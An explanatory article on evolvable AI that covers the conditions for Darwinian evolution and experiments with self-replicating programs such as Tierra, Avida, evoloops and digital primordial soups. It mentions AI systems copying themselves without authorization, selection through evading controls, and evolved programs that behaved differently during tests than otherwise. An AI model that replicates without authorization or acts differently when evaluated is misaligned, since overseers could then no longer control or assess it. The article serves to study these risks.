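# Evolvable AI: self-replicating software, open-ended evolution and the risks they may pose

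## What software needs in order to evolve

Evolvable AI refers to artificial-intelligence systems that can evolve in Darwin's sense. They leave copies that differ, later copies inherit the differences, and some variants leave more copies than others. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels set out the idea in the journal PNAS in April 2026. Their definition, given in the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. A component might be a prompt (the text that tells a language model what to do), a piece of code, or a set of weights (the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it does). A learning rule is the procedure by which a system changes with experience. Deployment conditions are the circumstances in which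 a system is used, such as which machines run it and what it has permission to do.

A system can meet this broad definition without being especially intelligent or able to copy itself unaided. The definition covers both "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what reproduces, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines what reproduces. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such systems may soon emerge and that people debating AI safety have underrated them. Whether they are right depends partly on what current AI can do and partly on the requirements for evolution in any system, which are few and much older than AI.

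### The three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which remain the statement of the conditions for evolution that biologists and philosophers cite most. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproductive success). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change.

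The listed conditions require neither genes nor life. Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural ones. Scarcity isn't required either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though neither takes anything from the other.

The 1970 wording is slightly too strict, however, because a population can evolve by natural selection even if only the trait is heritable, and not the reproductive advantage it gives. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives a counterexample. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation and height passes from parent to child, but in the next generation height makes no difference to the number of offspring. The population has still become taller.

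For Godfrey-Smith, inheritance also requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations, so quite sloppy copying can be enough. Variation doesn't have to be random either. Evolution can work on changes that already tend towards improvement, although selection then explains less of the result. This matters for software because the changes a language model makes when it rewrites a program are far from random, yet a population of such programs can still evolve. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, lists improvement by design and the inheritance of acquired traits among the ways AI evolution could outpace biological evolution.

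### Replicators, genomes and fitness

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, alone or with help from its surroundings, and whose copies can do the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, Richard Dawkins adopted the word in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) because he wanted a broader term than "gene". Evolution does not strictly require replicators, since sexual populations evolve even though a child of two parents is a copy of neither. But the term fits software, which mostly multiplies by copying.

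A replicator's genome is the information it passes on, such as a strand of DNA, a string of code, a prompt or a file of weights. Its phenotype is the body and behaviour that the genome produces. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, explains that the two are distinct even in Tierra and Avida, two well-known worlds of self-replicating programs, where they can look the same. The genome there is the list of instructions, and the phenotype is what happens when a simulated processor executes them. Selection acts on the phenotype, so two programs with different code but identical behaviour do equally well. A single altered character, however, can stop a program from working.

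A lineage is a chain of individuals linked by descent. A variant's fitness is the average number of viable offspring it leaves in its environment, though this definition needs care in two kinds of cases.

Counting offspring can give a misleading measure of fitness when individuals reproduce at different speeds. Godfrey-Smith imagines individuals of types A and B that all split into two, the A's after one day and the B's after two. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so a simple count makes the types equal. But the A's multiply by 2 each day and the B's by only about 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the A's take over. This would be the usual situation among programs that copy themselves at different speeds, so fitness has to mean offspring per unit of time.

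The other case arises when a whole lineage faces the same risk at once. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models individuals who each choose between two actions. Only one action succeeds in each round, and it is the same one for everybody. Suppose a success brings two offspring and a failure none, and the first action succeeds in 70% of rounds. A lineage whose members always choose the first action averages 1.4 offspring per member, the highest average possible, but it dies out the first time that action fails. If instead 70% of the members choose the first action and 30% the other, the average drops to 1.16, but the lineage grows by almost 9% a round over the long run. Matching the odds in this way gives the fastest long-run growth possible in the model. Identical copies of a program face this kind of shared risk, since a security patch that stops one copy stops them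 all.

### Von Neumann's machine

Inheritance is a puzzle for machines because it is not obvious how one could build another at least as complicated as itself. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem in the late 1940s. He concluded that machines below a critical size can only make something simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make others that are equally or more complicated.

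Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe the four parts of von Neumann's self-replicating machine in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. A constructor can build any machine from a coded description, using components from its surroundings. A copier can duplicate any description. A controller runs the constructor and copier in order. The fourth part is a tape that holds a description of the other three.

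To reproduce, the controller first gives the tape to the constructor, which reads it as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Then the controller gives the same tape to the copier, which duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it. Finally the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. If φ(X) stands for the description of a machine X, the whole process is:

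- the constructor turns φ(X) into X;
- the copier turns φ(X) into a second φ(X);
- when X is the constructor, copier and controller together, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape.

The machine thus uses the description both as instructions for building the offspring and as an object to copy into it. If the tape had to describe the entire machine, including the tape, its description of itself would have to contain another, and so on forever. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to describe itself. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, work the same way. They hold a piece of text and use it once as a template for the code and once as the text that fills the template.

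The double use of the tape also allows evolution. Offspring don't inherit damage to the machine's body, but a changed mark on the tape affects the offspring's body and is copied onto its tape, so all later generations inherit it. If the mark is in the description of the constructor, copier or controller, the offspring will probably be unable to reproduce. But the tape may also describe a device that plays no part in reproduction, and an error there produces a working machine that passes the changed device on to its own offspring. Living cells turned out to use their DNA in the same two ways. They read it to make proteins, and they copy it without reading it for the daughter cell.

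Ordinary software easily allows the double use, since a computer can both execute a file and copy it byte by byte without interpreting the bytes. But as Zhang and colleagues observe, copying a file takes an operating system, which the file does not contain.

### How fast selection works

Suppose a population contains 100 copies of a new variant and 9,900 of its rival, so the variant starts at 1%. In each round, every rival leaves ten copies, every variant leaves eleven (a 10% advantage), and the parents disappear. After one round there are 1,100 variants and 99,000 rivals, so the variant's share has risen only from 1% to 1.1%.

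It is easier to follow the odds than the shares. They begin at 1 to 99, and each round multiplies them by 1.1, so after *t* rounds they stand at 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> to 99. The variant reaches half the population when 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> equals 99:

*t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 = 4.595 / 0.0953 ≈ 48.2

| Round | Odds, variant to rival | Variant's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 12 | 3.1 to 99 | 3.1% |
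| 24 | 9.8 to 99 | 9.0% |
| 36 | 30.9 to 99 | 23.8% |
| 48 | 97.0 to 99 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 956 to 99 | 90.6% |
| 96 | 9,412 to 99 | 99.0% |

Halfway through the time it takes to reach 50% of the population, the variant still makes up less than a tenth. The size of the advantage matters more than the starting share. With an advantage of 1% instead of 10%, the variant takes about 462 rounds to reach half the population, whereas a variant that starts at one in a million with the 10% advantage needs only 145. Lewontin applies the same rule to pollen. In the evening primrose, pollen with one form of a gene fertilizes 2.7 times as many ovules as pollen with the other. Unless something opposes it, an advantage of that size cuts the inferior form to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations.

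Rounds vary in length. Forty-eight of them take less than a minute for a program that copies itself every second, but four years for a product that its makers replace monthly.

The calculation leaves out chance. Suppose limited space holds the population steady, and an improved variant leaves 1.1 surviving copies on average while its rivals leave one. The actual number varies at random around the average (a Poisson distribution). The line descended from a single carrier of the improvement then dies out about 82% of the time, but the lines of a hundred carriers almost never all die out. Most good variants therefore vanish while they are still rare, and a population may have to produce the same improvement several times before it becomes established.

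This kind of selection also can't favour the right variant until that variant exists. Lo and Zhao prove that in their model purely Darwinian adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals are rare enough at the start. When individuals can also learn and pass on what they have learned (Lamarckian inheritance), the time no longer depends on that initial rarity, because existing lineages move towards the best behaviour themselves.

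### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer wants to improve a city's bus timetable and writes a genetic algorithm, a program that generates hundreds of random timetables, estimates how long passengers would wait under each one, deletes the worst half, makes slightly altered copies of the rest, and repeats. The timetables vary, the copies resemble their originals, and some timetables leave more copies than others. They therefore evolve by any of the standard definitions, even though the program does all the copying. This could be called artificial rather than natural selection, but Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in that distinction, even within biology. The timetables have no control over the process, which stops when the engineer stops the program.

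A film file downloaded perfectly a million times replicates but does not evolve, because the copies do not vary and selection cannot act on them. If two versions of the film circulate and people prefer one, the population changes, but only until the other version is gone. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes explanations of how existing variants become common or rare from explanations of where new traits come from. With perfect copying, existing versions can become more or less common, but no new ones arise.

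Viruses cannot copy themselves without a host's machinery. Zhang and colleagues, following von Neumann, hold that a self-reproducing system makes its copy independently of other things. A virus does not meet that standard, but it still evolves. Lewontin describes an experiment that shows why evolution does not require independence. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme did all the copying and sometimes made mistakes. When a substance that slows copying was present, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates the mutant gains on the original more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. A computer virus depends on an operating system much as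 the RNA depended on the enzyme. This dependence does not prevent evolution, but it means an outsider could stop the copying by removing what the virus depends on.

The most awkward cases are things that persist without reproducing. If a disease kills more B's than A's and nobody has offspring, the share of A's rises. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and is inclined to count it as part of evolution by natural selection, but not as sufficient alone. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, go considerably further. In their simulations, units of two types, A and B, are produced by the environment rather than by parents, and every few steps an extinction wipes them all out. While an A exists, it changes its surroundings in a way that outlasts it and makes the environment more likely to produce A's later.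 When only A's could alter the environment and resources were unlimited, A's made up 83% of the population after two extinctions, even though B's had twice the starting rate of production.

Papale and colleagues conclude that evolution needs "memory", meaning some stability in the make-up of a population, and that inheritance from parent to offspring is only one source of it. They therefore redefine fitness as a unit's ability to increase the share of similar units. The software equivalent would be a program that never copies itself but leaves behind files or settings that cause its host to start more programs of the same type. This is a reasonable extension of the idea, and it means a ban on self-copying would not rule out every kind of selection. However, the simulations contain two fixed types and no new mutations, so they show sorting between existing types, as the two versions of the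 film do. Nobody has yet used the model to show new traits building up.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, translate Lewontin's conditions into things an inspector could look for in an AI agent, a system that acts on its own through software tools. Reproduction is the creation of new instances. Inheritance is the persistence of prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters (small sets of additional weights). Variation comes from rewriting, further training or merging models, and selection comes from rewards, benchmark scores, market performance or the evasion of controls. They add a condition of their own, access to an environment through means such as browsers and cloud computing. They propose asking, "Can this system become a lineage?"

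The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), thinks that modern AI already meets the conditions for evolution: developers copy models, the models vary, and people reuse some variants more than others. He is correct by Lewontin's definition, but bus timetables also meet these conditions, so meeting them tells us little about danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more cautious in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization, but say that this is not yet a consequence of evolution. They say the further step would be replication with heritable variation, which would make evolution that nobody controls possible.

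### Evolutionary computation and artificial life

Programmers have made software evolve for two different purposes. In evolutionary computation, engineers use selection to search for solutions, such as a good timetable. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in artificial media. Some of its researchers study digital organisms, programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer, to see what they evolve into.

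Taylor offers a way to tell the two apart. Every evolutionary system has to generate a phenotype from a genome, evaluate phenotypes to determine which reproduce, and reproduce the successful ones with variation. Each process can be extrinsic, meaning the programmer imposes it through a special mechanism, or intrinsic, meaning it results from the individuals' actions and the general laws of their world.

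| Process | Bus timetables | Digital organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the phenotype | A simulator runs buses to the timetable | The simulated processor executes the organism's own instructions |
| Evaluation | A formula scores the waiting times | There need be no score; some organisms copy themselves sooner or last longer |
| Reproduction with variation | The search program copies and alters the timetable | The organism carries the instructions for copying itself; errors creep in |

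Mixed systems are common, because a system can have either option in each row. The AI search programs that Lo and Zhao discuss, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, generate changes to computer programs, test them and keep the successful ones. These search programs belong in the same group as the timetables, however sophisticated the changes may be.

*Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes an experiment in which small neural networks live, die and pass on their genomes on a grid of cells. Nobody trains the networks or sets them an objective. In most runs that imposed a budget on the networks, cells died on schedule, surviving lineages refilled the space, and the population stayed roughly steady for 1,000 generations. In one long run without a budget, the grid filled up. Few cells died after that, so few new networks could form, and the population settled into stable colonies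 that shared the same genomes.

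## Self-replicating programs and what has evolved in them

The simulation copied the networks on that grid by picking one of a cell's living neighbours, duplicating its network and altering some of the numbers. In most of the well-known artificial-life experiments, the programs instead carry their own copying code. Selection can then also act on the copying process, because mutations can change how a program copies itself, and other programs can use its copying code or take it over.

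### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions, at the University of Delaware. He called this memory the soup. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes what happened after he placed a single program in it. This "ancestor" was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. Ray did not give it a task or score its performance.

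Programs in Tierra compete for memory and processor time. Each program owns the block of memory it occupies and can request a second block in which to build an offspring. Only the owner can write to a block, but any program can read or execute it. A routine named the slicer gives each program a short turn on the processor. Ray could make all turns equally long, which favours short programs because they have less to copy. He could also make turns proportional to a program's length, which favours neither short nor long programs.

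When the soup is about 80% full, another routine, the reaper, starts deleting programs from the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and programs that cause errors move forward, so the reaper tends to delete old and faulty programs first. Without the reaper, Ray told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger, "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born."

Variation came from errors that Ray introduced on purpose. The system flipped a random bit in the soup about once in every 10,000 instructions executed, and a bit in a new copy about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The simulated processors were also slightly unreliable, so an instruction to add one, for example, sometimes added two or nothing.

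Tierra's language has 32 instructions and identifies places in memory by patterns rather than numeric addresses. Two of the instructions, written 0 and 1, serve only as marks. A jump followed by the marks 0 0 0 1 sends the processor to the nearest complementary marks, 1 1 1 0, even if they are inside another program.

To reproduce, the ancestor finds the marks at its own beginning (1 1 1 1) and end (1 1 1 0), works out its length from their addresses, and requests a block of memory of that size. It then calls its copying procedure, which starts at the marks 1 1 0 0 and copies the program one instruction at a time. Finally, it splits off the offspring, which receives its own processor. The first offspring takes 839 executed instructions and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the soup contained some 375 programs, and the reaper began removing programs.

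### Why a parasite pays

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. Ray traces one to a single flipped bit in the third mark of the copying procedure, which changes 1 1 0 0 to 1 1 1 0. The new pattern marks the end of a program, so the mutant measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. It requests a block of that size and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying procedure.

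The offspring cannot copy itself on its own. When it calls the copying procedure, the processor searches the surrounding soup, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If an intact program (the host) lies within that distance, the processor jumps into the host's copying code, which any program may execute. The processor still holds the address and length of the 45-instruction parasite, so the host's code copies the parasite and then returns control to it. The parasite runs this code during its own turns, so the host loses no memory or processor time, and the only harm to the host is a new competitor.

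The parasite gains because it has less to copy. The ancestor executes about ten instructions for each one it copies. At the same rate, copying a 45-instruction parasite takes about 460 executed instructions, compared with 813 for the ancestor. If all programs get equal turns, a parasite surrounded by hosts could leave roughly nine offspring in the time its host leaves five. This advantage depends on how Ray set the slicer. If turns are proportional to length, the parasite gets only 45/80 of the host's time and it loses the advantage. Ray studied these relationships in detail only in soups that favoured small programs.

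The advantage also depends on the supply of hosts. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have none within reach, so their calls fail, and each failure moves them closer to deletion. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles like those of predators and prey.

### Hosts that fight back

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two copies of one such program, the parasite multiplied a little and soon disappeared, whereas with the ancestor it coexisted indefinitely. Resistant programs sometimes dominated a soup for long periods while parasites repeatedly appeared and failed to spread. Occasionally, parasites of 51 instructions did spread. Ray tested 15 variants of that length and found one that could live alongside the resistant host. It differed from the original parasite in one place, where seven instructions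 of unknown origin had replaced a single one.

Other hosts exploited the parasites. One had 80 instructions, 19 of which differed from the ancestor's. Its copying procedure jumped to the host's reproduction routine instead of returning control to the program that called it. That routine measured the host again and overwrote the address and length in the parasite's processor with the host's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the host. Ray called such programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites extinct.

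The soup then filled with close relatives, and programs evolved that could reproduce only beside one another. One type, 61 instructions long, relied on marks at the end of its neighbour to direct the processor back to its own beginning. This cooperation allowed programs to become shorter but made them vulnerable to cheats. These were programs of 27 instructions that appeared between two cooperators and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

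Parasites also affected how many kinds of program could coexist. Ray switched off mutation and started a soup with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, eight lengths remained. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite. Parasites also made inaccurate copies and moved pieces of code between programs, which was enough to keep a diverse soup evolving without any deliberately introduced errors.

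Ray made these relationships possible by letting programs execute one another's code and by having the processor search beyond a program's boundaries, but he did not design any of them.

### Avida's logic experiment

Ray mostly described what he found in individual runs. Avida, a later platform, let researchers run many populations under identical conditions and change one thing at a time. Each population occupies a grid of 3,600 cells with one program per cell, and each offspring replaces a neighbour or its own parent. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors initially caused an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring.

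Programs in Avida received processor time in proportion to their length, and more if they read in 32-bit strings and returned the correct result of a logic operation. The only logic instruction was NAND, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1, so programs had to build all other operations from it. NOT and NAND, the simplest operations, each doubled a program's processor time. The hardest was EQU, which gives 1 wherever two strings have the same bit. It needs at least five NANDs, and it multiplied the time by 32.

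The rewards multiplied one another. A program that performed all nine rewarded operations therefore got 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as an equally long program that performed none. Lenski and colleagues then varied which operations earned a reward:

| Rewarded operations | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
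| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU even though they produced more variants than those in the first, an average of about 21.5 million against 12.2 million. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster, but selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which EQU could be built. No particular simpler operation was necessary, since EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 cases in the middle row, which cover every way of leaving out one or two of the eight.

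Lenski and colleagues also reconstructed the complete line of descent in one population. EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever carried that genome. When the researchers undid this mutation in the program that first performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

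The researchers anticipated the objection that they had biased the result by rewarding intermediate steps, and replied that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediates. That answers the objection for biology, but for software the experiment also shows how much the choice of rewards matters. Avida's programs copied themselves, but people decided which abilities would help them make more copies.

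Avida has parasites too, but its designers built them in. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* (2023) explains that they run on processor time taken from their hosts, and that free-living programs cannot evolve into them. A parasite can infect only a host that performs at least one of the same logic operations. Hosts can therefore become resistant by evolving operations that few parasites perform, and parasites can evolve to match them. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) found that such arms races led to complex traits and to genomes with greater evolvability, the capacity to produce useful inherited variants.

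### Loops that evolve without a rule for evolution

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. A fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. In 1984 Christopher Langton, the founder of artificial life as a research field, designed a loop-shaped pattern that could copy itself on such a grid. Instructions circulate around the loop and cause it to build a second loop, which receives the same instructions.

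Langton's loops made only exact copies, and dead loops clogged the grid. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) recounts how Hiroki Sayama overcame both problems in the 1990s. He first added a "dissolving" state, which spreads through a failed pattern and erases it, making room for new loops. He then rewrote the rule so that loops could often survive collisions with one another, and published the result, the evoloop, in 1999.

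Variation among evoloops comes from these collisions. When one loop runs into another that is reproducing, the collision can change the instructions passed to the offspring, and offspring that still work pass the change on. Selection comes from crowding, since loops that copy themselves faster and survive collisions better take up more of the grid. The rule itself only determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of the four cells around it, and contains nothing about individuals, fitness or selection.

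The process is deterministic, so the same starting arrangement of the grid always leads to the same evolutionary history. Heritable variation therefore does not require random errors, because interactions between replicators can produce it.

The loops evolved towards the smallest size that could still reproduce. Researchers later recorded the instructions of every loop and found much more diversity than they had expected. The loops also kept evolving long after they had stopped shrinking. In 2007, researchers made a version in which colliding loops exchanged instructions, a simple form of sex. Two years later, they made the ability to exchange instructions heritable and showed that evolution could maintain it. With a slightly different rule, evoloops can also arise on a grid that contains no ancestor.

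### Replicators from random code

Ray, Langton and the Avida researchers designed their first replicators by hand, while others waited for one to appear. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces this second approach to Nils Aall Barricelli, a pioneer of computer evolution in the 1950s, who obtained self-replicating structures from populations of simple interacting elements. The computer scientist John Koza later noticed that random search could find self-replicating programs in the language Lisp, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

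*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and the University of Chicago, started with a soup of 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and these move the read and write positions, change a byte, copy a byte or control loops.

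In each round, or epoch, the system pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end, and runs the result as one program. Then it cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. No program enters or leaves, and there is no score. But a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. If *S* is a program that copies itself over whatever partner *F* it meets, then:

*S* + *F* → *S* + *S*

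Every such copy also destroys another program, so this soup needs no reaper.

Replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers used several controls to find out where they came from. When they stopped each run after 128 epochs, replicators had taken over in only three of 1,000 runs, so there can have been few replicators at the start. With no mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, replicators still took over in about half the runs. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

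They also added a single hand-written replicator to random soups, and it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time. A lone replicator often lands in the second half of a pair, where its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. Like other advantageous variants, new replicators usually disappear while they are rare.

In July 2026 a Google team that included two of the original researchers partly revised this account. The 2024 study detected replicators only after they had filled the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a direct test, which runs a program against random bytes five times in succession and checks whether most of its bytes survive in place. They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, to find the first replicator:

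| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs overwriting one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier to set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Choosing these mixtures required a little knowledge of the language, but they beat interaction between programs by a wide margin. Gradual mutation with the best mixture also beat interaction, so interaction is not an especially good way to find a replicator.

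A replicator cannot multiply without interacting with other programs. When Knierim and colleagues blocked programs from combining already copied pieces of code into longer ones, replicators still appeared but failed to take over.

The choice of programming language strongly affects whether replicators arise. In a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none after billions of executions, although a replicator they added by hand spread quickly. The shortest replicator they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. They suspect that replicators rarely arise in languages where the shortest possible one is long, but they don't think length is the only factor.

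### Copying and problem-solving together

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined a random start with tasks like Avida's. They filled a soup with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor that they simulated. They divided the programs into 32 groups, or niches, and gave each niche a formula to calculate. In every epoch the system tested each program on three inputs. By default, a program that failed had a 30% chance of being joined to another program and run. One that passed had a chance of up to 100%, which was lower the more steps it had used.

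Solving a task gave a program more chances to run beside another one but did not copy it, so programs that could copy themselves soon replaced correct programs that could not. Even so, programs that both copied themselves and solved their tasks evolved consistently from the random start.

The first successful copiers needed all 32 bytes for a long chain of copying instructions. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they had no room for calculations and displaced programs that could calculate. They were later replaced by copiers that used a single block-copy instruction. The new copiers needed only a few bytes for copying, which left space for problem-solving, and mutations damaged them less often. The same replacement happened when there were no tasks to solve, but more slowly.

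Most programs adapted to the deduction for steps by stopping as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that stopped during tests but kept running when joined to another program. They told the two situations apart using a part of the processor that held the input during a test, which was nearly always above zero, and held zero at all other times. The researchers had not rewarded programs for making this distinction, and the clue was an accidental result of how they had set up the processor.

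As in Avida, populations had to solve easier problems before they could solve hard ones. When all 524,288 programs worked on one task at a time, the populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest. Populations divided into niches did far better if programs were occasionally paired with programs from other niches (5% of pairings), because solutions to simple formulas could then spread to niches with harder formulas and be built on there.

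Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system copied the programs. Programs in that version solved more of the hard tasks than the self-copying ones did, because every byte was available for calculation and inheritance was reliable. Programs that evolved their own copying code reached solutions by more varied routes but were not better at solving problems. An engineer who only wants useful programs therefore has little reason to let them copy themselves.

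The grid of neural networks at the start of this section also has built-in copying, but no tasks. Each network has only 44 numbers. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* reports that populations died out in four of 24 long configurations. In those four, cells lived for only four generations and replaced their network with a mutated copy of a neighbour's about every second generation, so working networks rarely lasted long enough to spread.

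Selection on this grid only removed networks that let their own cell die, so the researchers describe the changes as drift, meaning random change among variants that can survive, rather than adaptation. At high mutation rates, the number of different genomes rose while the cells' visible states converged towards a single type. Heritable variation and death were enough to keep lineages changing, but nothing like Tierra's arms race appeared. One likely reason is that the networks could not interfere with copying.

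### What the designers supplied

All these worlds have limited space and some way of clearing it. Sayama and Nehaniv add limited space and limited lifetimes to conditions much like Lewontin's. A world of fixed size soon fills up and stops changing if nothing makes room. The worlds differ in how much else people provided:

| World | First replicator | Source of variation | What makes room | What helps a variant spread |
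|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Hand-written | Deliberate errors, careless parasites | The reaper | Fast copying, few errors, use of other programs |
| Avida | Hand-written | Deliberate copying errors | Offspring replace neighbours | Fast copying and rewarded logic operations |
| Evoloops | Hand-designed loop | Collisions | Failed loops dissolve | Fast copying, surviving collisions |
| *Computational Life* | None | Overwriting, random changes | Overwriting | Copying over other programs |
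| Cicala and colleagues' soup | None | Overwriting, random changes | Overwriting | The same, plus passing a test |
| Neural networks on a grid | Random networks that the system copies | Deliberate changes to copies | Cells die | Keeping a cell alive |

Programs evolved to do logic or arithmetic in only two of these worlds, the two where people chose the goal. In Tierra, the evoloops and the 2024 soup, evolution mostly produced better copying and, in Tierra, ways to exploit and resist other programs.

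The designers also supplied much of what the programs needed to reproduce. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* points out that in the automata of von Neumann and Langton, the rule for the cells is simple and the replicator itself contains the constructor. A Tierra program can be much simpler than these replicators because the simulated computer allocates memory, searches for matching marks and gives each offspring a processor.

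Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety. He worried that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers could become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate, whereas programs inside Tierra were only data to the computer that ran it. He also doubted that real machine code could support much evolution, because almost any change to it stops a program from working.

The Z80 experiments show that programs of 16 or 32 bytes can evolve in a real processor's instruction set. But whenever a program tried to reach memory outside its own pair, the simulation redirected it to a location inside, which protected faulty programs from a common way of failing.

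## Why some self-replicating programs can evolve and others cannot

Not every program that can copy itself can evolve. If every copying error kills the offspring that carries it, the survivors are all identical and selection has no differences to act on. Evolvability is the capacity to produce inherited variants that still work and are sometimes better. It depends on the language a program runs in, the layout of its code and the rate of copying errors.

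### Sterile replicators

Researchers usually start Avida with a hand-written ancestor, so its success at evolving might reflect the designer's skill. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) studied how well replicators that nobody designed could evolve. They generated three billion random programs from Avida's 26 instructions, a billion each at lengths of 8, 15 and 30. They counted a program as a self-replicator only if its offspring could also reproduce, which ruled out many programs that split into two halves that could not. They found 170 self-replicators: 6 of length 8, 58 of length 15 and 106 of length 30.

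Each of these replicators founded ten populations of 3,600 programs. The populations evolved for 1,000 generations, with a mutation in roughly one offspring in ten. Only faster copying could raise fitness. Most of the replicators more than doubled their fitness, but about 3% did not, and LaBar and colleagues called these sterile.

Their explanation uses a fitness landscape, in which every possible genome is a point, its height is its fitness, and neighbouring points differ by one change. A sterile replicator would be an isolated peak, because every instruction in it is essential and any single change stops reproduction. This is reasonable, but the researchers argued for it in general terms and did not test it on each sterile program. Their cut-off could also have misclassified as sterile a few replicators that were already copying themselves almost as fast as they could.

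The hand-written ancestor was not representative of the other replicators. In longer runs that rewarded logic operations, all 58 random replicators of length 15 evolved at least one operation in at least one of their ten populations. The hand-written program of the same length did worst, evolving any operation in only one of its ten populations.

So in Avida sterility is rare. But Avida's designers built its language to tolerate mutations, and most programming languages have no such tolerance.

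### Why ordinary code breaks

The replicator in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) is a 1,791-byte program, written in ordinary Python, that trains a small language model to reproduce the program's own text. The model's output, including any mistakes, becomes the genome of the next generation. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. One error changed the name the program used to save its trained model, so the rest of the system could not find the model.

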